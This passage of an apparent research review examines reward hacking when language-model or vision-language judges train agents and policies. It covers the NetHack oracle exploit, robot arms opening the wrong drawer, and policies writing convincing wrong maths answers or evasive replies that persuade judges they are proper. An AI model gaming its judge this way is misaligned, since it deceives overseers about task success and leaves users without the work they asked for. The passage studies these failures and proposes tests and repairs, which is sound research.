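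Sparing its pet doesn't show that the agent took on the judge's criteria. The instructions given to Llama 2 favoured a high score, so an agent that followed them literally would have killed the pet. Llama 2 rated messages about kicking a kitten among the worst, but every message in the lower half of the scale earned zero reward. The agent therefore received no penalty for attacking its pet, and may have spared it only because killing it earned no reward.

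Changing the prompt changed the agent's behaviour. Compared with a prompt that gave no hints about good play, one favouring gold led the agent to collect 106 percent more gold, one favouring combat led it to kill 150 percent more monsters, and one favouring descent led it to descend 17 percent more often. Like the results from Bai and colleagues' written principles, these don't show whether the agent followed the judge's criteria or its verdicts.

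In another experiment, the researchers stopped reducing the reward for repeated messages, and the agent fell into endless loops. Llama 2 had favoured interacting with armour and weapons, which normally make a player stronger. The agent kept seeking them even though this version of the game gave it no way to use them. Llama 2 had judged each message without information about which actions the agent could take or how often the agent had already seen the message. The agent followed the resulting reward instead of making progress through the dungeon, but it had started from random weights and may have had no separate idea of progress to follow.

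### The oracle task

In one NetHack task, the agent earns a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character several levels down. No earlier agent had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. Agents trained on only the task reward or only Llama 2's preferences never found the oracle. When Klissarov and colleagues added the two rewards, the agent completed the task about 30 percent of the time.

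It almost never left the first level. Its successful games went like this:

1. The agent survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It killed the mold and immediately ate the corpse.
3. The agent began to hallucinate, which in NetHack means that the screen shows monsters as characters from other parts of the game.
4. It found another monster and stayed close to it without attacking.
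5. The monster eventually took on the appearance of the oracle. The program that checks for success detected an oracle next to the agent and declared the task complete.

In an online discussion of the result, a commenter called quiet_NaN doubted that this could work so often. NetHack has about 385 types of monster, so the agent would need to spend about 137 turns beside a monster to have a 30 percent chance of seeing the oracle. A beginner's character would not survive that long. The commenter asked whether the program checked only for the @ symbol, which the oracle shares with about 80 other monsters. In that case, the agent could have stood next to a shopkeeper on the second or third level.

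One of the paper's two lead authors looked into it and replied that the check is specific to the oracle. The agent had also found that pressing Enter changes the hallucinated appearance without using up a turn, so it could stand beside a monster and press Enter repeatedly without giving the monster a chance to attack. If every appearance is equally likely, 1,000 presses would have about a 93 percent chance of showing the oracle at least once. The last stage therefore takes much less skill than the paper's description of a dangerous encounter suggests.

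The researchers also varied the prompt and the success check, training a new agent each time:

| Reward | Success check | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Original | Nothing useful |
| Llama 2's preferences only | Original | Cautious play, without finding the oracle |
| Both | Original | To hallucinate the oracle |
| Both, with a reworded Llama 2 prompt | Original | To go down the dungeon and find the oracle |
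| Both | Agent must not be hallucinating | To find the real oracle, with a lower success rate |

The reworded prompt kept the same standard of good play. The main changes were an instruction for Llama 2 to comment on uncertainty, the use of the word "improvement", and the replacement of "descriptions" with "messages" as the term for the texts. The rewording made no significant difference on the ordinary score task.

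### Whose mistake the agent exploited

The reward of 50 for finding the oracle came from an ordinary program, which looked for the oracle's symbol on a neighbouring square and counted a hallucinated symbol as a real one. The agent did not fool its language-model judge, because Llama 2 never judged whether the agent had found the oracle. It had compared messages from another agent's games before this agent began to train. The program would have been open to the same exploit even if people had written every other part of the reward by hand.

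Llama 2's preferences mattered because they taught the agent to survive and kill monsters. They may also have taught it to eat corpses, since two of the messages the reward network scored highest were questions about whether to eat one. An agent that often eats corpses will sometimes eat a yellow mold, and will then occasionally see an oracle. This explanation is untested, but it fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a policy first exploits mistakes it already tends to run into. It might also explain why rewording the prompt mattered so much, if the new wording made eating corpses less common early in training.

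Once the agent had completed the task a few times, the task reward would have outweighed the reward from the language model's feedback. With the published settings, finding the oracle was worth 500, while a new message rated one standard deviation above average was worth 0.1. One hallucinated oracle was therefore worth as much as 5,000 such messages, before any discount for the delay.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards which each produce aligned behaviour on their own produce misaligned behaviour when added together. They suspect it could also affect chatbots, whose developers often combine several rewards. But the agent trained on the task reward alone seemed aligned only because it had learned nothing and never reached a situation where the faulty check mattered. Its harmless behaviour was therefore no evidence that the task reward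 was sound. The researchers say that Llama 2's preferences gave the agent new abilities, which it could use to exploit the task reward. Making the agent more capable in any other way might have exposed the same flaw.

### What the three views make of this agent

The agent met neither of the standards it was trained on. Llama 2's instructions favoured going down the dungeon, and the task required finding the real oracle, but the agent stayed on the first level. This is some evidence against internalization, but it doesn't show much about language-model judges. The task reward was so much larger that even an agent with some attachment to Llama 2's standard would have had to give up a lot of reward to follow it. The agent may also have been unable to represent the task's standard correctly, because a hallucinated oracle looks like a real one on its screen, apart from a status word at the bottom,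 and earned the same reward.

The approval view predicts that a policy will exploit a faulty check whenever it can, and this agent's policy did. But the agent had no concept of a success check, so it can't have been reward-seeking in Højmark and colleagues' sense. At most, it pursued something it could see, such as having the oracle's symbol beside it.

On the heuristic view, the strategy is a chain of habits, each triggered by a visible cue. The agent attacks when it sees a yellow mold, eats when it sees the mold's corpse, and presses Enter when a monster is nearby during a hallucination. PPO can build this chain backwards. Once the critic has learned that standing next to a monster while hallucinating usually leads to a large reward, PPO starts to reinforce eating the corpse, and later killing the mold. Waiting for thousands of turns doesn't require a plan either, because Llama 2's preferences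 had already rewarded staying alive. The length of the strategy is therefore weak evidence of a goal unless the agent can also adapt when a step changes.

Two changes to the game could have tested this without retraining. First, the researchers could have put a real oracle a few squares from the agent on the first level. An agent that wanted to be next to the oracle should have walked over to it, while one that relied on the chain of habits would probably have kept waiting for a mold. Second, they could have started the game with the agent already hallucinating. An agent that wanted to reach the oracle's symbol should have gone straight to the nearest monster, while one that hunted molds out of habit might still have looked for a mold first. The agents that learned to find the real oracle don't answer the question, because they were trained from the beginning under a different prompt or a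 different check.

### Labelling the agent's own play

Llama 2 judged another agent's games, which creates two problems. The reward network can become outdated, as Lee and colleagues warned. The researchers also needed an agent that had already learned from the game's score to collect useful recordings. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues removed both problems in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) by having a language model label an agent's messages while that agent was training.

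ONI sends new messages to Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and newer model than the Llama 2 model used before, and doesn't wait for the labels. Over a run of two billion steps, the model labelled about 810,000 messages, roughly 0.04 percent of what the agent saw. In the simplest version, it labelled each message helpful or unhelpful, and the agent earned a reward whenever a message already labelled helpful came up again. A second version trained a small network on the labels to rate unfamiliar messages as well. In a third, the language model compared pairs of messages, as Llama 2 had done.

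The second version matched the older method on every task except the oracle, where it still did well. It beat the older method on three of four measures of progress when the agents trained only on the language model's feedback. Online labelling evidently works about as well as the older method, and it needs no recordings from a score-trained agent. Zheng and colleagues note that the oracle task is open to reward hacking, but they don't describe how their agents completed it, so some of those successes may involve hallucinated oracles.

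Online labelling keeps the judge up to date with the agent's behaviour but doesn't necessarily correct the judge's mistakes. In the versions that label single messages, ONI has the language model label each distinct message only once. If the model wrongly labels a message as helpful, that label stays, however often the agent exploits it.

A comparison in the same paper also weakens the case that good play reflects the judge's understanding of the game. Zheng and colleagues built a reward that measured only how similar the words in a message were to those in a sentence describing the goal. Agents trained on it came close to those trained with a language model, and sometimes matched them. On the three tasks where the researchers removed the rule that reduces the reward for repeated messages, the word-matching agents failed completely. So a reward that roughly identifies good messages and gives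 more weight to new ones is enough for much of the early game.

The researchers trained some agents to collect gold without killing monsters, and others to kill monsters without collecting gold. Word matching produced nearly identical agents, because both instructions mention gold and monsters. With a language model as the judge, one agent concentrated on gold and the other on fighting. The judge's understanding of "without" therefore affected the agents' behaviour, although its prompt also included labelled examples that the researchers had changed to suit each goal. The agents never saw the judge's prompt, so an agent can learn a distinction like this from the reward without understanding the instruction.

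### When Gemini sets the tasks and marks them

SIMA 2 starts with far more knowledge than the NetHack agents because it is a version of Gemini. It learned first from recordings of people playing, then from reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could verify, so most of its training did not depend on a language-model judge. Gemini scored recordings of the agent's play only in a later stage, which *SIMA 2* calls self-improvement. In that stage, another Gemini model can propose the tasks.

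The researchers tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that they had kept out of the agent's earlier training. They began with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries, sleeping in a shelter and opening the menu of a workshop. At first, the agent passed Gemini's threshold of 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, it passed the threshold on every task, and its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience in the game.

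These scores came from the same kind of Gemini judge that supplied the training signal, so they could have risen because the agent exploited a blind spot in the judge, as in Simonds and colleagues' Countdown experiment. *SIMA 2* gives no error rate for the judge after its initial calibration against human preferences. The comparison with people is also less impressive than it sounds, because the rubric penalizes unnecessary actions, and a person may finish a task but look around more than the rubric allows.

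A second experiment, in which Gemini also chose the tasks, provides better evidence. Gemini concentrated on skills where the agent's scores were low, such as using ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu. When the researchers then gave the trained agent instructions by hand, it got much further through the game's sequence of technologies than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The game only lets a player build a shelter after meeting its requirements, so at least some of the improvement was real and not just a matter of satisfying the judge.

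The researchers also tested whether the gains carried over to new worlds. They used Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates realistic, explorable scenes, and trained SIMA 2 only on urban scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more out of 100, and on most of the test tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom. This transfer could come from a general skill at finding named objects or from a general tendency to produce recordings that Gemini scores highly, but not from a habit tied to the look of one street.

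The team tried to distinguish deliberate from accidental success in its main evaluation, which used programs and human raters. On some tasks, the sign of success had to stay on screen for several seconds, and on others the agent could take only a few more actions after finishing. The paper describes the first rule as selecting for "more intentional behavior", because an agent that recognizes it has finished should pause. But SIMA 2's training data included examples of staying still after finishing a task, so pausing could be a habit.

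SIMA 2 can read, so researchers could give it a test that they couldn't give the NetHack agents. They could ask it to put out a campfire and tell it truthfully that the judge will see only the first few seconds of the recording, in which the agent walks up to the fire. An agent that had taken on the task as its goal should still put out the fire. If the agent stopped at the fire, but put it out when told that the judge would see the whole recording, that would be evidence that it was pursuing the judge's score.

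## What robots learned from vision-language judges

To reward a robot arm for fitting a nut onto a peg, a programmer has to write code that locates both objects in a camera image, and this code breaks easily when the scene changes. A vision-language model can assign the reward using only the video and a sentence describing the task.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm on the nut task, with a vision-language model's yes or no as the only reward. Over five training runs, the judged reward rose but the arm never completed the task. Without better instructions, such judges often output "yes" as soon as the arm had picked up the nut, and sometimes output "no" when the nut was on the peg.

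An arm has to pick up the nut before it can place it, so a policy is likely to get the judge's mistaken yes long before it succeeds. After that, placing the nut earns nothing extra, and the policy may even lose a reward it was already getting. Lyu and colleagues' idea of exposure fits this case well, because the judge accepts something that almost any partly trained arm will do.

The researchers' remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instruction before training starts. A second vision-language model proposes new wordings, and the software tests each one on clips from a few demonstrations that a person has labelled. The test gives a hundred times more weight to rejecting failures than to accepting successes. An instruction that makes the judge reject every clip therefore scores almost perfectly, so the software has to start the search several times to avoid getting stuck on one. Policies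 trained with the improved instructions did better in simulation, and a real robot arm learned to put a lid on a pot. The policy received neither instruction, so the improvement came entirely through the judge's verdicts.

### How good the judges are

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 recordings of real robots. Each model rated the robot's progress from 1 to 5, and none did well across all the tasks. They also trained policies in simulation with judges of varying accuracy, and the more accurate judges tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

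The researchers then trained two judges of their own. Most existing robot recordings show successes, so they created failures by pairing a video with an instruction that the robot had not carried out, or by cutting the video short. The two judges ranked first and fourth of the 22 tested. A real robot learned more from the larger one, RoboReward-8B, than from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but it learned most from people's ratings.

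Average accuracy is weak evidence of whether a judge applies one standard throughout. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) took recordings from the same collection and changed only the wording of the task. One judge gave a recording 1 out of 5 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 out of 5 when the sentence began "After picking radish".

They collected 21,673 rewordings for 2,390 recordings. Some replaced words with synonyms, some rearranged the sentence, and some described the end state instead of the action, or the reverse. Three language models checked that each rewording kept the original meaning. In a sample of 210 candidates, the models caught 24 of the 25 that people considered different in meaning. The table shows the results for rewordings that switched between action and end state, counting scores of 1 or 2 as failure and 4 or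 5 as success.

| Judge | Recordings that got both a failure and a success | Rewordings that reversed the original verdict | Average error (points out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 26% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.1 | 30% | 10% | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 5% | 0.97 |
| RoboReward-8B | 11% | 4% | 0.45 |

Larger models were no steadier than smaller ones from the same family, and letting a model reason first helped some judges and hurt others. The three general-purpose judges in the table had nearly the same average error but were not equally useful. When Jeung and colleagues had each judge pick the best of 20 recordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did barely better than chance, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came much closer to the best available. The researchers did not train policies with these judges.

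A developer usually keeps one wording of the judge's prompt throughout training, so the policy faces a fairly consistent standard. But that wording partly determines the standard, much as rewording Llama 2's prompt changed how the NetHack agent completed the oracle task. Even a policy that perfectly adopted its judge's standard might have adopted a different one if the developer had used a synonym.

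### Learning from random movements

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) relies more on the judge than most robot experiments do. Its policies started with random movements and had no demonstrations or success signal, only the judge's reward. Each policy received two camera views and the position of the arm. The 40 tasks, six of them on real robots, included opening drawers, pressing buttons and picking up cans.

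The judge SOLE-R1 is fine-tuned from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. It compares successive video frames, reasons in words about what has changed, and reports progress on a scale from -100 to 100. Policies trained with it succeeded in at least half of their test attempts on 24 tasks. Policies trained with GPT-5 as the judge reached that success rate on 7 tasks, and those trained with Gemini reached it on 5.

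To find out why policies failed, the researchers compared perceived success, the highest progress score the judge gave during an attempt, with true success, the highest real reward. They call a failure reward hacking if perceived success is high and true success is low. If both are low, they call it signal-limited, meaning that the judge correctly gives the attempt low scores, but those scores are too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from.

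With GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro as judges, most failures were reward hacking, and in many of them the judge reported high progress while true success stayed near zero. These judges scored a gripper close to an object as a grasp, or an object hidden from view as lifted. With SOLE-R1 as the judge, most failures were signal-limited. The arm hovered near an object or repeatedly tapped a handle, and kept getting low scores.

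The researchers also reviewed 100 recordings by hand and assigned each failure a main cause. The judge wrongly detected success in 42 percent of the failures with GPT-5, 38 percent with Gemini-3-Pro and 9 percent with SOLE-R1. Failures with SOLE-R1 more often occurred because it missed a brief event, such as first contact or the release of a latch (34 percent).

Schroeder and colleagues were testing their own judge, SOLE-R1, and the comparison was uneven in other ways. They had trained SOLE-R1 to give this kind of progress score. It received images from an external camera and a wrist camera, along with the first frame of the attempt. GPT-5 and Gemini received only the external view at the current and previous steps, though the researchers chose this input because it worked best for those models on ten simple tasks. An attempt counted as a success if the robot met the success condition even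 for a moment. Each real-robot task had one training run.

Experiments on SOLE-R1 avoid most of these problems because they compare versions of the same judge. When the researchers removed realistic failures from the judge's training data, policies hacked it more often. When they removed its written reasoning, more failures became signal-limited. The policies learned the same way in both cases, and the judge's errors determined how they failed.

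These policies started with no aims from earlier training and never saw their judge, GPT-5, yet they learned to get high scores from it without doing the task. As in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, a policy could exploit the judge's blind spots without looking for them.

### The wrong drawer

A developer who checks true success will notice that a policy trained with GPT-5 isn't doing the task. *CRITICHACK*, Luo and colleagues' study of robots that open drawers and stack cubes, found a problem that this check would miss.

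A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open, and the researchers counted a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled it out by more than another 20 millimetres and failed to open the middle one. The robot's policy had first learned from demonstrations of the correct task, and it opened the middle drawer in 17.2 percent of attempts.

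The judge was Robometer, a vision-language model built to score robot videos. It received eight frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and the reward was its estimated probability of success in the last frame. Other policies trained on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The researchers then ran some of the policies on a real robot arm without further training, with 120 attempts for each type of reward.

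| Training reward | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real robot: success | Real robot: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| True opening of the middle drawer | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on re-rendered video | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

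Training against Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training against the true signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Wrong-drawer failures rose in all five policies trained against Robometer, and in three more in a repeat of the experiment. On the real robot, policies trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer nearly three times as often as before training.

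Robometer looked accurate by the usual measure, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. That figure was 0.850, where 0.5 would be guessing. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, it was 0.539. Most failures were attempts that achieved very little, and Robometer ranked successes above those with a figure of 0.914. Wrong-drawer attempts made up 72 of the 424 failures, or 17 percent, so the overall figure is:

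0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

The researchers then rescored stored videos under different instructions. When the instruction named the top drawer, Robometer still gave videos of the middle drawer opening a higher average score (0.75) than videos of the top one opening (0.60). When the instruction was to pick up a cup, scores for both fell below 0.02. Robometer evidently distinguished the kind of action the instruction called for, but not which drawer it named. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake, despite training on videos paired with the wrong instructions.

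In effect, both judges rewarded opening a drawer. Before training, Robometer gave wrong-drawer attempts an average score of 0.61 and successes 0.64, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty predicts that both will become more common and low-scoring failures less common. A second starting policy, which already had some training against visual judges, followed the same pattern. When the researchers compared its attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training, 302 ordinary failures had become successes and 189 had become wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes had become wrong-drawer failures.

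### Predicting which cube the robot would stack

Luo and colleagues used the same reasoning to make predictions before training. In their second task, a robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy. It chose cubes mostly by position. In one of the two scenes, with a decoy of nearly the same red, it took the cube in one position in 74 percent of its stacks, and still took the cube in that position in 78 percent after the researchers swapped the cubes.

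Robometer also gave higher scores when the robot took the cube from the second position, whichever cube it was. When the near-red decoy was in that position, stacking it earned 0.67 on average, compared with 0.55 for stacking the target. The researchers therefore predicted that training would make wrong stacks more common in this arrangement, and the rate of wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent. They predicted no increase with the two cubes swapped, and the rate fell from 18 percent to zero.

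In a third arrangement, the target was always in the first position and the decoy was either near-red or blue. Robometer scored stacking a blue decoy from the second position at only 0.17. The researchers expected the policy to learn a single position preference for both colours, and expected the low scores for blue decoys to determine that preference. Wrong stacks again fell to zero with both decoys.

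These predictions suggest a check to run before training. Developers could record the starting policy's attempts, label them by outcome, and see whether the judge scores wrong-object attempts above the attempts they would replace. The check predicted the result correctly in all nine studies that trained the whole policy, though the researchers made two of those predictions after training. It needs between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check only covers outcomes that the labels distinguish, so someone has to think of the relevant kind of failure first.

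The repair changes the video that Robometer scores. After each attempt, the software goes through the simulation's stored states, puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting place, and renders the frames again. In the new video of a wrong-drawer attempt, the arm moves but the upper drawer stays where it was. The average score for such attempts fell from 0.61 to 0.19, and policies trained on the new videos did about as well as those trained on the true signal. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had risen to 69 percent, they fell to zero.

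Rendering the video again without resetting the objects did not help, so the improvement came from resetting them. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object moved. It made the drawer policy much worse, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer. The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can move objects back.

### What the drawer policy learned

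The policy trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer almost as often as the right one, so it did not learn to pursue "open the middle drawer" above all else. The remaining possibilities are that it learned to aim for any open drawer or for whatever Robometer scores highly. Or it may have had several habits of reaching and pulling, and training made the higher-scoring ones more common.

Counting outcomes can't distinguish between the three explanations, because they all predict that the policy will open each drawer more often and make fewer attempts that achieve nothing. Robometer's scores for the two drawers were so close that even a policy aiming for the highest score would have had little reason to prefer the middle one.

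Another experiment by Luo and colleagues shows that wrong-drawer failures can rise even when a policy learns very little. Their policies turn random noise into movements, guided by camera images. Here the researchers froze the whole network and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences for each attempt. On the drawer task, the selector consisted of 24 adjustable numbers and received no camera images. In one run against Robometer, wrong-drawer failures still rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. The selector could only make some of the frozen policy's existing behaviours more frequent, and could not represent a drawer or a judge.

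When the researchers trained the whole network, the policy could in principle have learned new behaviours. To estimate how much of the result could be explained by the policy using its existing behaviours in different proportions, they reweighted the starting policy's attempts until the average reward rose as much as it had in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures. The actual increases across eight training runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. Most of the change therefore looks like a shift among behaviours the policy already had, though some of the extra wrong-drawer failures may come from new or improved movements.

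The stacking task with two colours of decoy gives another reason to think the policies learned habits. A policy that had learned what Robometer rewards in each situation would have stacked the decoy when it was near-red, for 0.67 instead of 0.55, and the target when the decoy was blue. The trained policies never stacked a decoy of either colour, so they missed some reward that a fairly simple rule would have earned. A habit of taking the cube in the first position would explain this, and so would a real aim to stack the bright red cube. The aim seems less likely, because the same starting policy learned to stack the decoy when training used only near-red decoys in the second position.

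The researchers tested each trained stacking policy only in the arrangement it had trained on. They could easily have tested these two explanations by swapping the cubes afterwards, without more training. A policy that had learned a habit of reaching for a certain position would have started stacking decoys, while one that aimed for the bright red cube would have reached for it in its new position.

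Researchers could test the drawer policy by locking the upper drawer. A policy that aims for an open drawer should give up on the stuck handle and try another, while one with a habit of pulling that handle should keep pulling. This policy is clumsy, though, so it might fail to reach another drawer even if it was aiming for one. To allow for this, researchers could start some attempts with the arm beside the middle handle and measure how often the policy opens that drawer.

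Neither test would show whether a policy is trying to get a high score. Robometer scores video from a separate camera whose footage the policy doesn't receive, and the policy can't read, so nobody can tell it that the scoring has changed. Researchers could run a test like the one suggested for SIMA 2 on a robot policy built on a language model. After training it against the original Robometer, they could truthfully tell it that Robometer will now score a video in which every drawer except the middle one has been put back, and check whether it stops opening the upper drawer.

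## What language-model policies do when the judge changes

Researchers can use text to change what a language model believes its judge rewards, then see whether its behaviour changes to match. They can also leave the policy unchanged and have a different judge, or a program with an answer key, score its answers. This second method is easier and shows whether the training judge's scores measured what its criteria described, but it reveals less about the policy's goals.

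### Checking the scores against an answer key

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, answer school mathematics problems several times each and judge its own answers without a key. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted, and tested it on 1,319 new problems with an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge had seen. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 percent before training to 94 percent afterwards, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent.

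If a is the policy's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f its false-positive rate, then the share of all answers it accepts is:

a·t + (1 − a)·f

Before training, this was 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651, or about 0.72. Accuracy and t barely changed, so almost all of the increase came from f, which rose from 0.651 to about 0.91.

An untrained copy of the judge also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after training (89 percent, up from 65, on a smaller sample). The answers themselves had therefore changed, so the increase wasn't just the result of the judge, which was the same model as the policy, becoming more lenient. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than before and neatly laid out, with bad arithmetic.

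Even if the judge accepts every wrong answer, its acceptance rate can exceed the true accuracy by no more than the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou had kept that share high by stopping the policy from reasoning before it answered. When policies could reason, they started with an accuracy of 76 to 88 percent, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. The danger is therefore greatest for a policy working near the limit of its ability. Even there, only three of five runs showed exploitation in a repeat with a Gemma model from Google.

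The flat accuracy is weak evidence about the policy's aims, because the policy had little room to improve. When Zhou rewarded it for matching the answer key instead, its accuracy rose by only about 3 points. But with that reward, its answers did not become more convincing to the judge. A policy that had adopted "be correct" as its standard would have had no reason to make its mistakes more convincing. A policy that sought approval would have had a reason to do so, and one that had only learned habits could have done it without any goal.

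### When a second judge makes the same mistakes

Most tasks that need a judge have no answer key, so researchers usually check the policy with a second judge. Zhou tested this check by having other models judge the same wrong answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
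| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

If the three judges in the last row had made their mistakes independently, they would have unanimously accepted about 48 percent (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92) of the wrong answers after training. They unanimously accepted 55 percent. Zhou's figures imply that only about 23 percent of the answers all three judges accepted were correct, hardly better than the 20 percent for all answers.

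Llama and Gemma had no part in this training, so the policy can't have learned their particular weaknesses. It had learned to write answers that look right, and many language models accept such answers. Using all three models as the training judge raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41 to 73 percent. It also raised the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in that training, from 56 to 85 percent.

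The judges could have caught most of these errors. When Zhou told Qwen3-4B to recompute the solution and reject the answer if unsure, it still accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing answers, it accepted 1.2 percent. This remedy works only when the judge can solve the problem and the answer can be matched exactly, so it doesn't yet extend to essays or medical advice.

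A policy can get high scores from a second judge even after it has stopped doing its task. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge, which scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, and trained some of them to reproduce its reasoning as well. They then trained policies against these smaller judges.

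When the judges gave only a score, the policies' training rewards rose while their gold-standard scores fell. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the policies earned very high gold-standard scores, including on new requests. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned a systematic way to avoid the user's request while persuading the judge that this was the proper response. The policies learned this even though the researchers had already added a rule to the judge's prompt to discourage manipulative answers.

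The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for the popular benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, where a small Llama policy beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons. It isn't surprising that the judges shared a weakness, since the training judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b. Still, a researcher who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the policy had learned the gold standard and could apply it to new tasks.

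Wang and colleagues found a milder case after deliberately adding a flaw to the training reward, a bonus for answers that contained self-praise. After a Qwen3-4B policy was trained with this bonus on instruction-following tasks, its score on a separate instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, however, it scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 before training and 8.5 for a policy trained without the bonus. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge shares some of the preferences the policy had learned to exploit, though differences this small could also be due to chance.

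*Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for reward hacking by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family, although Zhou's policy fooled judges from other families too.

### One rubric, two judges

Yang and colleagues changed both the criteria and the verdicts when they repaired the rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria fixed and changed the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others.

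A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the policies' answers. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
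| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the policy's apparent new successes failed the rubric. The same difference between judges appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, where the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving. Both policies started from the same model and used the same rubrics, so the judges' verdicts caused the difference.

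The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for points the answer never stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. Policies trained against GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many of these mistakes as those trained against GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same and hardly changed during training. A policy that had learned its judge's particular weaknesses might have concentrated on them. The steady proportions are consistent with policies that mentioned more and more relevant-sounding material, although such broad groups could hide some specialization.

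Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that they call the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten answers to a question with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy would find those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view. If it moves towards zero, the policy's ordinary answers are becoming more like the ones it writes when it can read the criteria. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the gap closed throughout training. With GPT-4o-mini, it closed until partway through, then levelled off or widened again. In every run, the gap closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97.

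"Internalization" in this sense is too weak to identify a goal, because a policy could close the gap by habitually covering the points that rubrics usually mention. The measure also doesn't test cases where following the criteria lowers the policy's reward. It still gives some evidence against the optimistic view, because a policy that had adopted the criteria early in training should have kept them when the weaker judge began to reward something else.

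A policy can also get worse by following the criteria more closely. After the medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy to the original on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it judged overall quality without them. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and under 9 percent rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. A policy that had fully internalized the rubrics could show the same decline.

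The panel may also have blind spots, although its members agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other. The researchers trained only one policy per condition, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

### Giving the judge a critic

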